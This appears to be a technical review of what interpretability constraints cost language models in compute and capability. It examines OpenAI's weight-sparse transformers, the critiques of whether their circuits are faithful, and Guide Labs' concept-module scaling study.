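Rudin (2018), writing about a different part of machine learning in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score, based on more than 130 factors, that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted this about as well.

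Rudin's explanation is that finite data can't single out one best model. Many different models fit about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. The set of good models is called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

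R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ }

where F is a class of models, f\* is the one with the lowest training loss and θ is the tolerance.

The simplest theorem from Semenova and colleagues assumes that the simple models are a random sample of F. If a share *r* of F is good, the chance that none of N simple models is good is about (1 − r)^N. With r = 1% and 526 simple models, that chance is about 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random sample, so another theorem assumes instead that every good complex model has a simple one close to it, and that models close together have similar losses. A larger Rashomon set then contains more simple models. But the first of these assumptions comes close to assuming the conclusion, and researchers have to justify it for each kind of model.

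Semenova and colleagues looked for the effect in 38 tabular datasets, with θ set at 5 percentage points of error. They estimated the Rashomon set's share of all decision trees of depth seven, and trained five common types of model on each dataset. Where the share was large, the five models' accuracies were within about 5 points of each other, and the models also did well on new data. Even a large share was only about one tree in 10³⁹, so random sampling can't be why simple models did well. The datasets must have had structure that simple models could capture.

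Noise in the data seems to be part of the reason readable structure need not reduce capability. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* argues that people who suspect their data is noisy should expect simple models to perform well.

The 2023 paper also found, across 19 datasets, that good models make up a larger share of a simple model class than of a complex one.

### Does this carry over to language models?

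Large neural networks have many near-equivalent solutions, known together as the Rashomon set. Madsen and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation describes one arbitrary member of this set, since another training run could give an equally good model with different internals. They present their own method as a way to constrain the set during training. Their argument supports choosing a readable model if one exists, but it doesn't show that one exists, because even a very large set can contain no readable models.

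Rudin ties her claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. For images, she cites networks that classify birds by comparing parts of the picture with learned prototypes. These were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, also focus on noisy tabular problems. Researchers have been slow to extend methods for estimating the Rashomon set beyond such problems. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes its method as the first for computer vision.

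Language differs from tabular data in ways that weaken the argument. Semenova and colleagues treat similar performance across different kinds of model as a sign of a large Rashomon set, but in language, performance differs a lot between models. Larger models keep outperforming smaller ones, and LSTMs need far more compute than transformers to reach the same loss. Text is noisy too, but developers train on so many tokens that even small differences between models show up.

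The usefulness of a readable model in the Rashomon set also depends on the tolerance that defines the set. Five points of error may be acceptable when comparing simple classifiers, but in a language model a gap of just 0.05 nats can be equivalent to a several-fold difference in compute. A readable model could therefore belong to the Rashomon set and still require too much compute for a developer to want it.

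Whether readable structure reduces capability depends largely on whether the network has spare capacity. A network with more neurons than its task requires can solve the task in many ways, some of which may be readable. A language model sized to get the lowest loss from a fixed budget has little spare capacity, because additional useful features would always lower its loss. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that the same small network could settle into solutions with single-meaning neurons or with mixed ones, depending on the path training took, so some of the mixing was avoidable. Wider layers made single-meaning neurons more common but required more compute.

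### When a constraint helps

A constraint can improve a model if it matches the structure of the data, especially when data are scarce. Semenova and colleagues use a bound of roughly √(ln N / (2*n*)) on the gap between training error and error on new data, for a class of N models and *n* training examples. With a thousand examples, the bound is about 8 percentage points for a million models and 34 points for 10¹⁰⁰. With a billion examples, it is below 0.1 points for both. A simpler class therefore has an advantage on a small medical dataset, but this particular advantage nearly disappears at the scale of language-model training.

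Readability can also help people improve a model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting them helped more than changing the algorithm. Developers of language models might benefit in the same way, but a comparison of loss at equal compute would not measure that benefit.

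A reply to *Interpretability isn't Free* suggests that requiring readable structure might help training, because modules with clear interfaces could make it easier to coordinate changes across a network and to escape poor solutions. This is speculation, though constraints do sometimes improve training. Liu and colleagues cite nGPT, a transformer whose internal vectors must all have the same length, which trains faster and performs better than a standard transformer. However, they attribute this to stronger superposition, so the result does little to support the case for readable networks.

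Saving compute is the more promising route. If a constraint lets a network skip most of its arithmetic, as sparse experts do, the developer can use the saved compute for a larger network, which may recover the capability lost to the constraint.

A constraint still needs checking even if it appears not to reduce performance. Gwern, a writer quoted in the forum post, worries that pressure to look readable while keeping the loss low could produce a simple "surface" network, with the actual computation hidden. The measured penalty would then be small because the constraint had not made that computation readable.

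## Weight-sparse transformers: 100 to 1,000 times the compute

Of the methods for making a language model interpretable that have published compute figures, setting most of the network's weights to zero requires the most compute. According to Gao and colleagues, it multiplies the compute needed for both training and running the model by 100 to 1,000. Their paper, which OpenAI released in November 2025 and which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes in detail how the constraint affects a network but gives no calculation for that range.

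### Training a network that is mostly zeros

The networks are small transformers in the style of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). Most have eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and a context of at most 256 tokens. Gao and colleagues trained them only on Python code, which they generated with larger OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens of it are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary code.

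Training goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient, which gives the change in each weight that would lower the loss. It covers every weight, including those at zero.
2. Update the weights with AdamW, which scales each change using running averages of that weight's past gradients.
3. In every matrix, keep the largest weights, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. Each matrix keeps the same fraction.
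4. Repeat, lowering the fraction as training goes on. The network starts fully dense, and the fraction falls in a straight line over the first half of training until it reaches its target, about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models. The largest and sparsest models did better when this phase, called annealing, took up 80% of training.

A weight at zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it one of the largest in its matrix. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

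The constraint also covers the embeddings and biases, and a milder rule keeps only one activation in four in most places in the network. The one component that stays dense is a table that holds, for every pair of tokens, how much the first raises or lowers the score of the second as the next token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4 million entries, but each one is easy to interpret. The table also means that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

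### Counting the edges in a circuit

A network can have many zero weights and still be hard for a person to follow, so Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations of some Python code. In one, the network has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, to choose between `.add` and `+=`, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

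For each task, the researchers look for the smallest circuit that can do it. The circuit's nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and single points at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. To find the circuit, the researchers attach an on-off switch to every node and train the switches while keeping the weights fixed, with a penalty for each node that stays on. A node that is off outputs its average activation over the training data instead of zero, a procedure called mean ablation. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15 nats on the task, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The readability score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in the circuits for the 20 tasks.

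This measure gives the 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the network severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The four main components have a total of 41 edges to the rest of the network, so most of their connections serve some other purpose.

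Another circuit determines whether the network closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would make the network close only one bracket. The full network, not just the circuit, made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is better evidence that the researchers understood the network than a small circuit alone, because the prediction concerned inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

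Researchers needed about a day to examine each of the three circuits by hand, even though they had chosen ones that looked simple. They only partly explained the circuit that tracks a variable's type. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the networks' computation remain uninterpreted.

### The trade-off between loss and circuit size

Gao and colleagues report what happens to loss and circuit size when they change one setting at a time. Lower is better for both.

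| Change | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| More zeros, same total parameters | Worse | Smaller |
| More total parameters, same number of nonzero ones | Better | Smaller |
| More training tokens | Better | Usually larger |

Setting more weights to zero trades capability for interpretability, and increasing the total number of parameters improves that trade-off. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights has fewer of them per neuron, which makes each neuron easier to trace. It can also hold more information in the positions of those weights, because specifying which L₀ of N weights are nonzero takes roughly L₀ log N bits.

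Widening a network is the most reliable way to improve both readability and capability, but it also increases the compute penalty on existing hardware. Doubling the width quadruples the entries in each matrix. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, so does the number of useful multiplications, but a GPU running ordinary dense code does four times as much work.

The curve improves with size over the range that Gao and colleagues could test, but they describe scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, while keeping the network interpretable, as an unsolved challenge. At 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, a network with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total, so the compute required is probably part of the difficulty. They did not fit a scaling law to their results, so estimates of how the penalty changes with size have to come from other work on sparse networks.

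### Where the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from

Gao and colleagues give the range of 100 to 1,000 in their discussion of limitations, but they don't list the training FLOPs of a sparse and a dense model with equal loss, or say which models the two ends of the range refer to. Later papers repeat the figure without testing it. For example, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* as a reason to look for a method that needs less compute.

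A simple calculation gives a similar range. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, ordinary dense code does 1,000 multiplications for every useful one. When 1 in 100 is nonzero, it does 100. Suppose a sparse network is about as capable as a dense network with the same number of nonzero weights. Running it with dense code would then take 100 to 1,000 times as much arithmetic as running an equally capable dense network. The assumption is reasonable, and if anything the sparse network should be slightly better, because spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over a larger network lowered the loss in OpenAI's experiments.

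This would also explain why the paper gives the same range for training and for running a model. Several of the inefficiencies it describes occur only during training, so they can't explain why inference takes so much compute.

#### Skipping the zeros

Code that skips the zeros does less arithmetic, but it runs without the tensor cores, which makes an H100 about 16 times slower. Based on that ratio alone, skipping should be faster whenever fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%. If running time below that point falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, sparse code would be about 10 times faster than dense code when 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. This would reduce a 1,000-fold penalty to about 100-fold, even though the sparse code does 1,000 times less arithmetic.

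The difficulty is moving the data. A modern GPU copies weights from memory in large contiguous blocks and multiplies whole blocks at once. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights has about 33 nonzero weights among its 32,768 entries, scattered in no regular pattern. The chip must either move the whole block, wasting nearly all of its memory bandwidth, or fetch the 33 weights one by one.

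A more regular pattern of zeros helps only a little. NVIDIA's chips have a mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. It can at most double the speed, and OpenAI's tests generally fell short of that. Sparse activations raise similar problems. Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports speedups of just over 20% at billion-parameter scale, using code written specifically to exploit the activations' sparsity.

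#### Costs that arise only in training

Training requires three multiplications of about equal size for each weight matrix. The first carries the activations forward, the second carries the error signal back to the previous layer, and the third computes the gradient for the weights. The first two multiply by the sparse weights and could skip the zeros. The third multiplies activations by error signals, and its output has an entry for every weight, including those at zero. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times faster.

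Almost all of that output is wasted, because only the weights that stay nonzero after the next round of zeroing matter. But the gradient helps determine which weights stay nonzero. Gao and colleagues think a program could estimate which ones will, or spread the work of choosing them over many steps.

The optimizer causes a similar problem with memory. AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, so a network with a billion weights needs two billion averages, even if only a million weights are nonzero. Early in the project, the researchers tried keeping the averages only for the most important weights, but the results got noticeably worse. They suggest trying simpler algorithms that store less.

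Annealing also limits the savings. If the share of nonzero weights falls linearly from 100% to almost zero over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. If annealing takes 80% of the run, the average is about 40%. Hardware that skipped every zero without overhead would therefore still do a quarter or more of a dense network's arithmetic. This looks fixable, since schedules that removed most of the weights within the first few steps reached a similar final loss.

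The sparse networks also have many dead neurons, which waste compute because they contribute nothing to the output. To prevent this, the researchers kept at least four nonzero weights for every neuron. That made the loss worse, and they aren't sure they would do it again. They hope for better ways of restarting dead neurons, but give no estimate of how much compute these would save. Selecting the largest weights also takes significant time, though a faster search for the cut-off value already reduces it.

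#### What better engineering could not remove

Gao and colleagues believe that the problems with gradients, optimizer memory and annealing are all tractable. They left them unsolved because the fixes would have required rebuilding their code in a way that slowed research. They argue that the hardware disadvantage, however, is fundamental. A chip for dense networks can pass numbers between neighbouring multipliers in a fixed grid, whereas a sparse network can have connections anywhere. Any chip for sparse networks must therefore use some of its area for wiring that takes each weight to the right place, which leaves less area for arithmetic. They conclude that weight-sparse models can never do these calculations as efficiently as dense ones.

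The argument convincingly shows that each useful multiplication will always take more compute in a sparse network, but not how much more, so it doesn't rule out a penalty below 100. Based on the H100's raw throughput, each one takes 16 times as much, so a sparse network that needed no more useful multiplications than its dense equivalent would have a penalty of about 16. Nobody has come close to this in practice, and training would be harder to speed up than inference. Still, only part of the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty of OpenAI's 2025 method is inherent to sparse networks.

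A 16-fold penalty would still be large. The paper suggests combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, partly for efficiency, but doesn't test this.

### Bridges to dense models

A developer could avoid the extra compute needed to run a sparse model by deploying a dense model and using a sparse one only to explain it. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connecting the two with what they call bridges. Each attention and MLP layer is preceded by a bridge, which has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back.

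The sparse model learns to predict code as usual, but its loss has extra terms for the bridges. One penalises translation errors. Others penalise differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge at some layer and finish in the other. With L bridged layers there are 2^L possible mixtures, so training uses only those with a single crossing.

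In the first experiment, both models had four layers. The researchers gave them code in which a double quotation mark opened a string, and found the channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of mark. They set this channel to its value for a single mark and used the bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second experiment, they tried to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True`, which needs a colon after it. The effect was in the right direction but weaker.

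Even with bridges, most of the training compute is still needed, because explaining everything a dense model does would require training a sparse model that is about as capable. Gao and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive for a frontier model. They suggest explaining only the frontier model's behaviour on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. A smaller sparse model would be enough for that, but researchers would have to know in advance which inputs matter.

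Gao and colleagues also propose studying sparse models for their own sake. In a forum post announcing the work, they give their main aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Patterns found in that model might then turn up in frontier models. For this to work, sparse and dense models must compute things in similar ways. As preliminary evidence, they report that the same tokens are hard for both kinds of model to predict. The correlation between their losses on individual tokens is 0.93, against 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is weak support, because two models could have similar losses on each token and still have very different internals.

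A short post by a member of the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes weight sparsity as a very straightforward way to guarantee sparse connections, but one that comes "at a terrible cost". The post describes having to train a new model as a downside that the researchers accept because the circuits are so clean.

Yan and colleagues avoid training a sparse model altogether. They take a weight matrix W from a finished dense model and look for two sparse matrices whose product is close to it:

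W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can switch these units on and off to find circuits, much as they do with the nodes of a sparse network. The fit concentrates on the activations the model produces in practice, because a sparse product can't reproduce W equally well for every input. Replacing one matrix this way took less than 1% of the data rival methods needed for the same accuracy, and the resulting circuits usually had fewer edges.

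The dense model loses no capability this way, because it stays in use. The largest test, on the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B, replaced only one matrix. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2, but had to retrain the nonzero values to correct the accumulated errors. Their method is a form of post-hoc interpretability, so the units in A and B may not correspond to steps the model takes.

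### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit is faithful if it performs a task in the same way as the full network. If small circuits aren't faithful, they do little to justify a hundredfold increase in compute. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated OpenAI's experiments with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and on the third, two of the three sparse models had somewhat smaller ones. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori gives four reasons to doubt that they were faithful.

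The search could find circuits for nonsensical tasks. In the ordinary version of one task, the network completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, and the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task took about 10 nodes, so the nonsensical one was harder, but a network that had never learned it should arguably contain no circuit for it.

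Some circuits left out an essential step. In one, an attention head attended equally to every token, whereas in the full network the same head attended from the end of the sentence back to the name. The circuit still worked because the only nodes left responded strongly to names and barely to anything else.

Individual nodes also had different meanings in the circuit and in the full network. One was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full network. Another identified questions in the circuit, but in the full network its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question.

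The fourth problem was that circuits could fail on new inputs. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should match the gender of the first name. The search used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 of the circuits reached the required loss. Many of these used the wrong rule and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full network answered such sentences correctly 81% of the time, so it must have used a different method.

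Drori concludes that the method of finding circuits is flawed, not weight sparsity itself. An important difference from OpenAI's study is that Drori set inactive nodes to zero instead of to their average. Drori did this because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, however, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. Drori's models were also smaller than OpenAI's largest, and the sparse ones had at most 1.3 million nonzero weights.

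Gao and colleagues had already conceded part of Drori's objection when they acknowledged that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In this stricter test, researchers replace supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs and swap activations that are supposed to mean the same thing, and the network should perform as before. Gao and colleagues also showed that removing a circuit ruins performance, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a node can be essential to the full network and still play a different role in the circuit. The full network's failure on long lists is a better answer, at least for that one circuit, because the explanation correctly predicted it.

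The dispute is about the benefits of sparsity and doesn't change how much extra compute it requires. The figure of 16 comes from a search that can produce circuits the network doesn't use. The same search was also run on the dense models, so some of the error may cancel out, but this remains unconfirmed until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter method, which Drori proposes as a next step. One suggestion in the replies to the post is to let an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off, so that a circuit counts only if it still works under the worst choice. Barez and colleagues warn that strict tests of this kind are often hard to pass, because networks tend to have several routes to the same answer.

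### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also test readability without searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters. They used one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's study, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

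The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at the rule for where the weight matters. For example, one rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would otherwise pass without explaining anything.

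They then checked the best rule for each weight on text that the language model hadn't seen, first on one sample and then on ten.

| Model | Type | Weights passing on one new sample | Weights passing reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori | Sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori | Dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All the percentages refer to nonzero weights. An earlier version of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reported 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, figures that match the results on one sample. The stricter test lowers every figure but widens the relative gap between Drori's two models from about twofold to more than sixfold. The ranking also stayed the same whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the percentages varied by up to 30 points.

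This is good evidence that sparsity makes a network more readable, and it doesn't depend on the disputed search for circuits. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. Some of them may have a simple meaning that the rules couldn't express, because the rules used only nearby tokens and couldn't include conditions such as whether a phrase referred to a person. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks failed badly when the rule could use only the current token, but passed when the rule could also use up to eight earlier tokens.

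Explanations of single weights can reveal detail that a label for a whole neuron would miss. One neuron in OpenAI's model appears to detect numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that these explanations describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes once it is active, and most of them amount to looking up a single token in a list.

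## Concept modules in language models of up to 8 billion parameters

A concept module constrains a network much less than weight sparsity does, because only the last step before the output has to be interpretable. Guide Labs has trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters with such a module, and reports that the performance penalty is small and does not grow with scale.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Guide Labs. The company's home page, *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, lists venture-capital backers and advertises Clarity, a product that shows users which part of a prompt was responsible for an output. The company therefore has a commercial interest in claiming that interpretability reduces performance only slightly. But its technical report, by Madsen and colleagues, describes failures as well as successes, and most of the reasons to doubt the claim come from the report's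 own tables.

### How the module splits a prediction

An ordinary transformer passes its final internal state, the vector h, straight to the output layer. The module adds four steps in between:

1. Two small networks read h. One gives each of 33,732 labelled concepts an activation between 0 and 1. The other does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts.
2. Every concept has its own learned vector. The module multiplies each vector by the concept's activation and adds up the results, which gives k̂ for the labelled concepts and û for the discovered ones.
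3. It subtracts both sums from h. What is left is the remainder, ε = h − k̂ − û.
4. It passes the sum k̂ + û + ε to the output layer.

The logit of a token *y* is the dot product of that sum with a vector W*y*, which gives the exact split:

logit(*y*) = k̂·W*y* + û·W*y* + ε·W*y*

Each of the first two terms splits into one number per concept. Suppose the concept "legal" has an activation of 0.9, and the dot product of its vector with the one for the token "court" is 2. The concept adds 1.8 to the logit of "court". If the other labelled concepts add 0.2, the discovered ones 0.7 and the remainder 0.3, the logit is 3.0. Switching "legal" off would lower the logit by exactly 1.8, as long as the remainder stayed the same. In the finished 8-billion-parameter model, called Steerling-8B, only the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones count towards a prediction, which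 keeps the list of contributions short enough to inspect.

In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". This explanation identifies the topics behind the answer, but not the steps by which the transformer's 32 layers produced it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing interpretability as a guarantee for particular questions about a prediction, not a claim about every neuron or attention head.

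### Training the module

The module needs text labelled with concepts, which Guide Labs produces with a system called Atlas. A language model first tagged a sample of 44 million chunks of text, each typically a few sentences long. Guide Labs then clustered about 14 million distinct tags into the 33,732 concepts, and a smaller model labelled the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

The training objective adds up four losses, with equal weights:

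1. The language-modelling loss is the usual penalty for poor predictions, computed on the module's output.
2. The concept loss penalises the module for missing a labelled concept or detecting one that is absent. A label covers a whole chunk, so the module works out the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − Π(1 − k*t*), where k*t* is its activation at token *t*. Activations of 0.5 at two tokens and 0 elsewhere give 0.75.
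3. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û and the part of h that the correct labelled concepts leave unexplained. A perfect reconstruction would leave no remainder.
4. The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the labelled ones.

The reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the part of the module that produces the discovered concepts. The body of the transformer learns from the other two losses, so most of the interpretability training does not interfere with learning to predict text.

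The language-modelling loss can also make the concept labels incomplete. If it helps prediction, training may push the activation for "sports" to carry hidden information about gender as well. To discourage this leakage, Guide Labs replaces the module's predicted concepts with the correct ones for part of the training. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, phasing out the correct concepts entirely made no difference to capability, but it lowered the score for how well the concept vectors matched their names from 3.7 to about 2.6 on a five-point scale.

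The reported training compute for Steerling-8B excludes labelling the corpus. The labelling model has 0.6 billion parameters, so running it over 1.5 trillion tokens takes roughly 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. A developer can reuse the labels for later models.

### The module's share of the network

The concept library has a fixed size, so the module's share of the network falls as the transformer grows. The parameter shares in the table come from the configurations Madsen and colleagues list, and the extra arithmetic comes from their formula for training FLOPs per token.

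| Transformer without module | Module's share of all parameters | Extra arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 89% | 190% |
| 85 million | 55% | 52% |
| 400 million | 26% | 19% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 4% | 3% |

This part of the penalty shrinks as models grow only because the concept library stays the same size, and at 8 billion parameters it is close to negligible. But Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. By the same formula, a million labelled concepts would add about 90% to the arithmetic of an 8-billion-parameter model. The percentage would be smaller for a much larger model, so the overhead at frontier scale depends on how fast the library grows.

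### The scaling study

Madsen and colleagues used the IsoFLOP method to compare two pairs of models, each with one model that has the concept module and one that doesn't. One pair is autoregressive, predicting tokens in order as most language models do. The other pair are diffusion models, which learn to fill in tokens hidden at random and can generate several at once. All the runs used the same text, optimizer and learning rate, and the compute budgets for models with the module include the module's own computation.

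The loss exponent in the table is the *a* in L = kC^(−a), so a larger value means loss falls faster with compute. The brackets give 90% intervals.

| Model | Budgets, in FLOPs | Loss exponent | Irreducible loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 0.060 (0.058–0.062) | 1.857 (1.52–1.93) |
| Autoregressive with module | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.070 (0.067–0.072) | 1.193 (0.61–1.36) |
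| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 0.053 (0.049–0.057) | 2.658 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion with module | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.072 (0.070–0.074) | 1.942 (1.00–2.10) |

In both pairs, loss falls faster with the module, and the intervals for the slopes don't overlap, although the company's summary describes lines with the same slope and a small constant gap. Taken literally, the exponents mean that with every tenfold increase in compute, the module's relative disadvantage shrinks by 2.3% of the loss for autoregressive models and by 4.3% for diffusion models. An autoregressive model that started with a 5% higher loss than the unconstrained model would match it after a little over two tenfold increases, and would have a lower loss beyond that.

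Madsen and colleagues don't claim that this would happen. They attribute the steeper slope to the oversized modules in the smallest models. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the study did not measure the slope for large models. Once the module is a negligible part of the network, the lines could be parallel, or the loss could fall slightly more slowly with the module than without it.

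The estimates of irreducible loss have the same problem. Both models in a pair learn from the same text, and routing predictions through concepts can't make that text more predictable. Yet the estimate is 0.66 nats lower with the module in the autoregressive pair and 0.72 nats lower in the diffusion pair, probably because the fit lowers it to accommodate the small models' poor results. The intervals reflect scatter in the measurements but not this distortion, so they make the estimates look more certain than they are. This study could not have detected a slight increase in the true irreducible loss caused by the module.

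For diffusion models, the floor also depends on how researchers estimate the loss. The exact loss is too hard to compute, so they estimate an upper bound by hiding tokens at various rates. Four versions of this estimate gave floors from 1.93 to 3.35 nats for the same set of models without a module. Madsen and colleagues therefore sensibly compare losses only within a pair. But they chose diffusion for Steerling-8B partly because it suits their interpretability methods. Training with hidden tokens teaches the model to represent missing information, which makes it meaningful to ask how a prediction would change without a given word. If diffusion itself reduced capability, that reduction would belong in the penalty too, and comparing two diffusion models can't measure it.

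The compute range is also narrower than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets they list differ by a factor of 17 for models without a module, 31 for models with one, and about 50 overall. The two kinds of model share budgets of 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and have nearly the same budget at about 10²⁰. The loss gaps at those budgets would be the most useful numbers for a developer, but Madsen and colleagues plot the losses without tabulating the gaps or converting them into compute multipliers.

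The meaning of "offset" varies. In one passage the module shifts the scaling exponents by a fixed amount, and in another it adds a fixed amount to the loss. These can't both be true, because a change in the exponents makes the gap in loss vary with compute. Even if the gap stayed constant in nats, the extra compute needed to close it would grow with scale.

An earlier comparison by Ismail and colleagues also points to a small penalty. They trained each kind of model at three sizes, with and without the module, and found nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks. They called interpretability a "fixed tax". However, they gave each pair the same transformer instead of the same compute, and benchmark accuracy doesn't distinguish small models well.

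Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that this module only slightly reduces performance in small and medium-sized models. They show no sign that the penalty grows rapidly with model size, but they don't establish that it is fixed.

### What happens without the remainder

To explain the original state h, the module splits it into three parts, including a remainder, that always add up to h. In use, the output layer therefore receives exactly the vector it would have received without the module. Any loss of capability has to come from the module's effect on training or from the compute it uses, which makes a low penalty much less surprising.

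Training does discourage the model from relying too heavily on the remainder. Besides using the reconstruction loss, Guide Labs randomly drops the remainder at a rate between 10% and 30%, depending on the training stage.

Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the remainder, so that every prediction was built entirely from concepts. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer and up to 30 billion tokens. The model without a remainder had a higher loss from the start and never caught up. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations, it levelled off at about 0.31, against 0.36 for the model with a remainder. Guessing scores 0.25, so removing the remainder cut the model's advantage over chance by about half. Madsen and colleagues call the penalty large and persistent. They kept the remainder partly because they didn't know how the penalty would change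 at larger scale.

The small reported performance loss therefore applies only to modules that keep this uninterpreted pathway. Nobody has published a scaling curve for modules without it, which are closer to what most people would mean by a model that predicts through readable concepts.

The ablation's poor result may not hold for every module without a remainder. To save memory, Guide Labs builds the vectors of all 101,196 discovered concepts from only 256 shared directions. The internal state of the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 2,304 dimensions, so the discovered concepts can span only a ninth of them. When Madsen and colleagues removed this restriction, the concepts' share of the prediction rose from about 80% to 90%, with no change in capability. Doing the same in Steerling-8B would have made this part of the model about 15 times larger. An unrestricted module might need the remainder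 less, but Madsen and colleagues did not test one without it, because each of their tests changed only one setting.

Two other results are hard to reconcile with the ablation. Ismail and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy with an earlier version of the module that has no remainder. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the finished model, reports that removing the remainder after training has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

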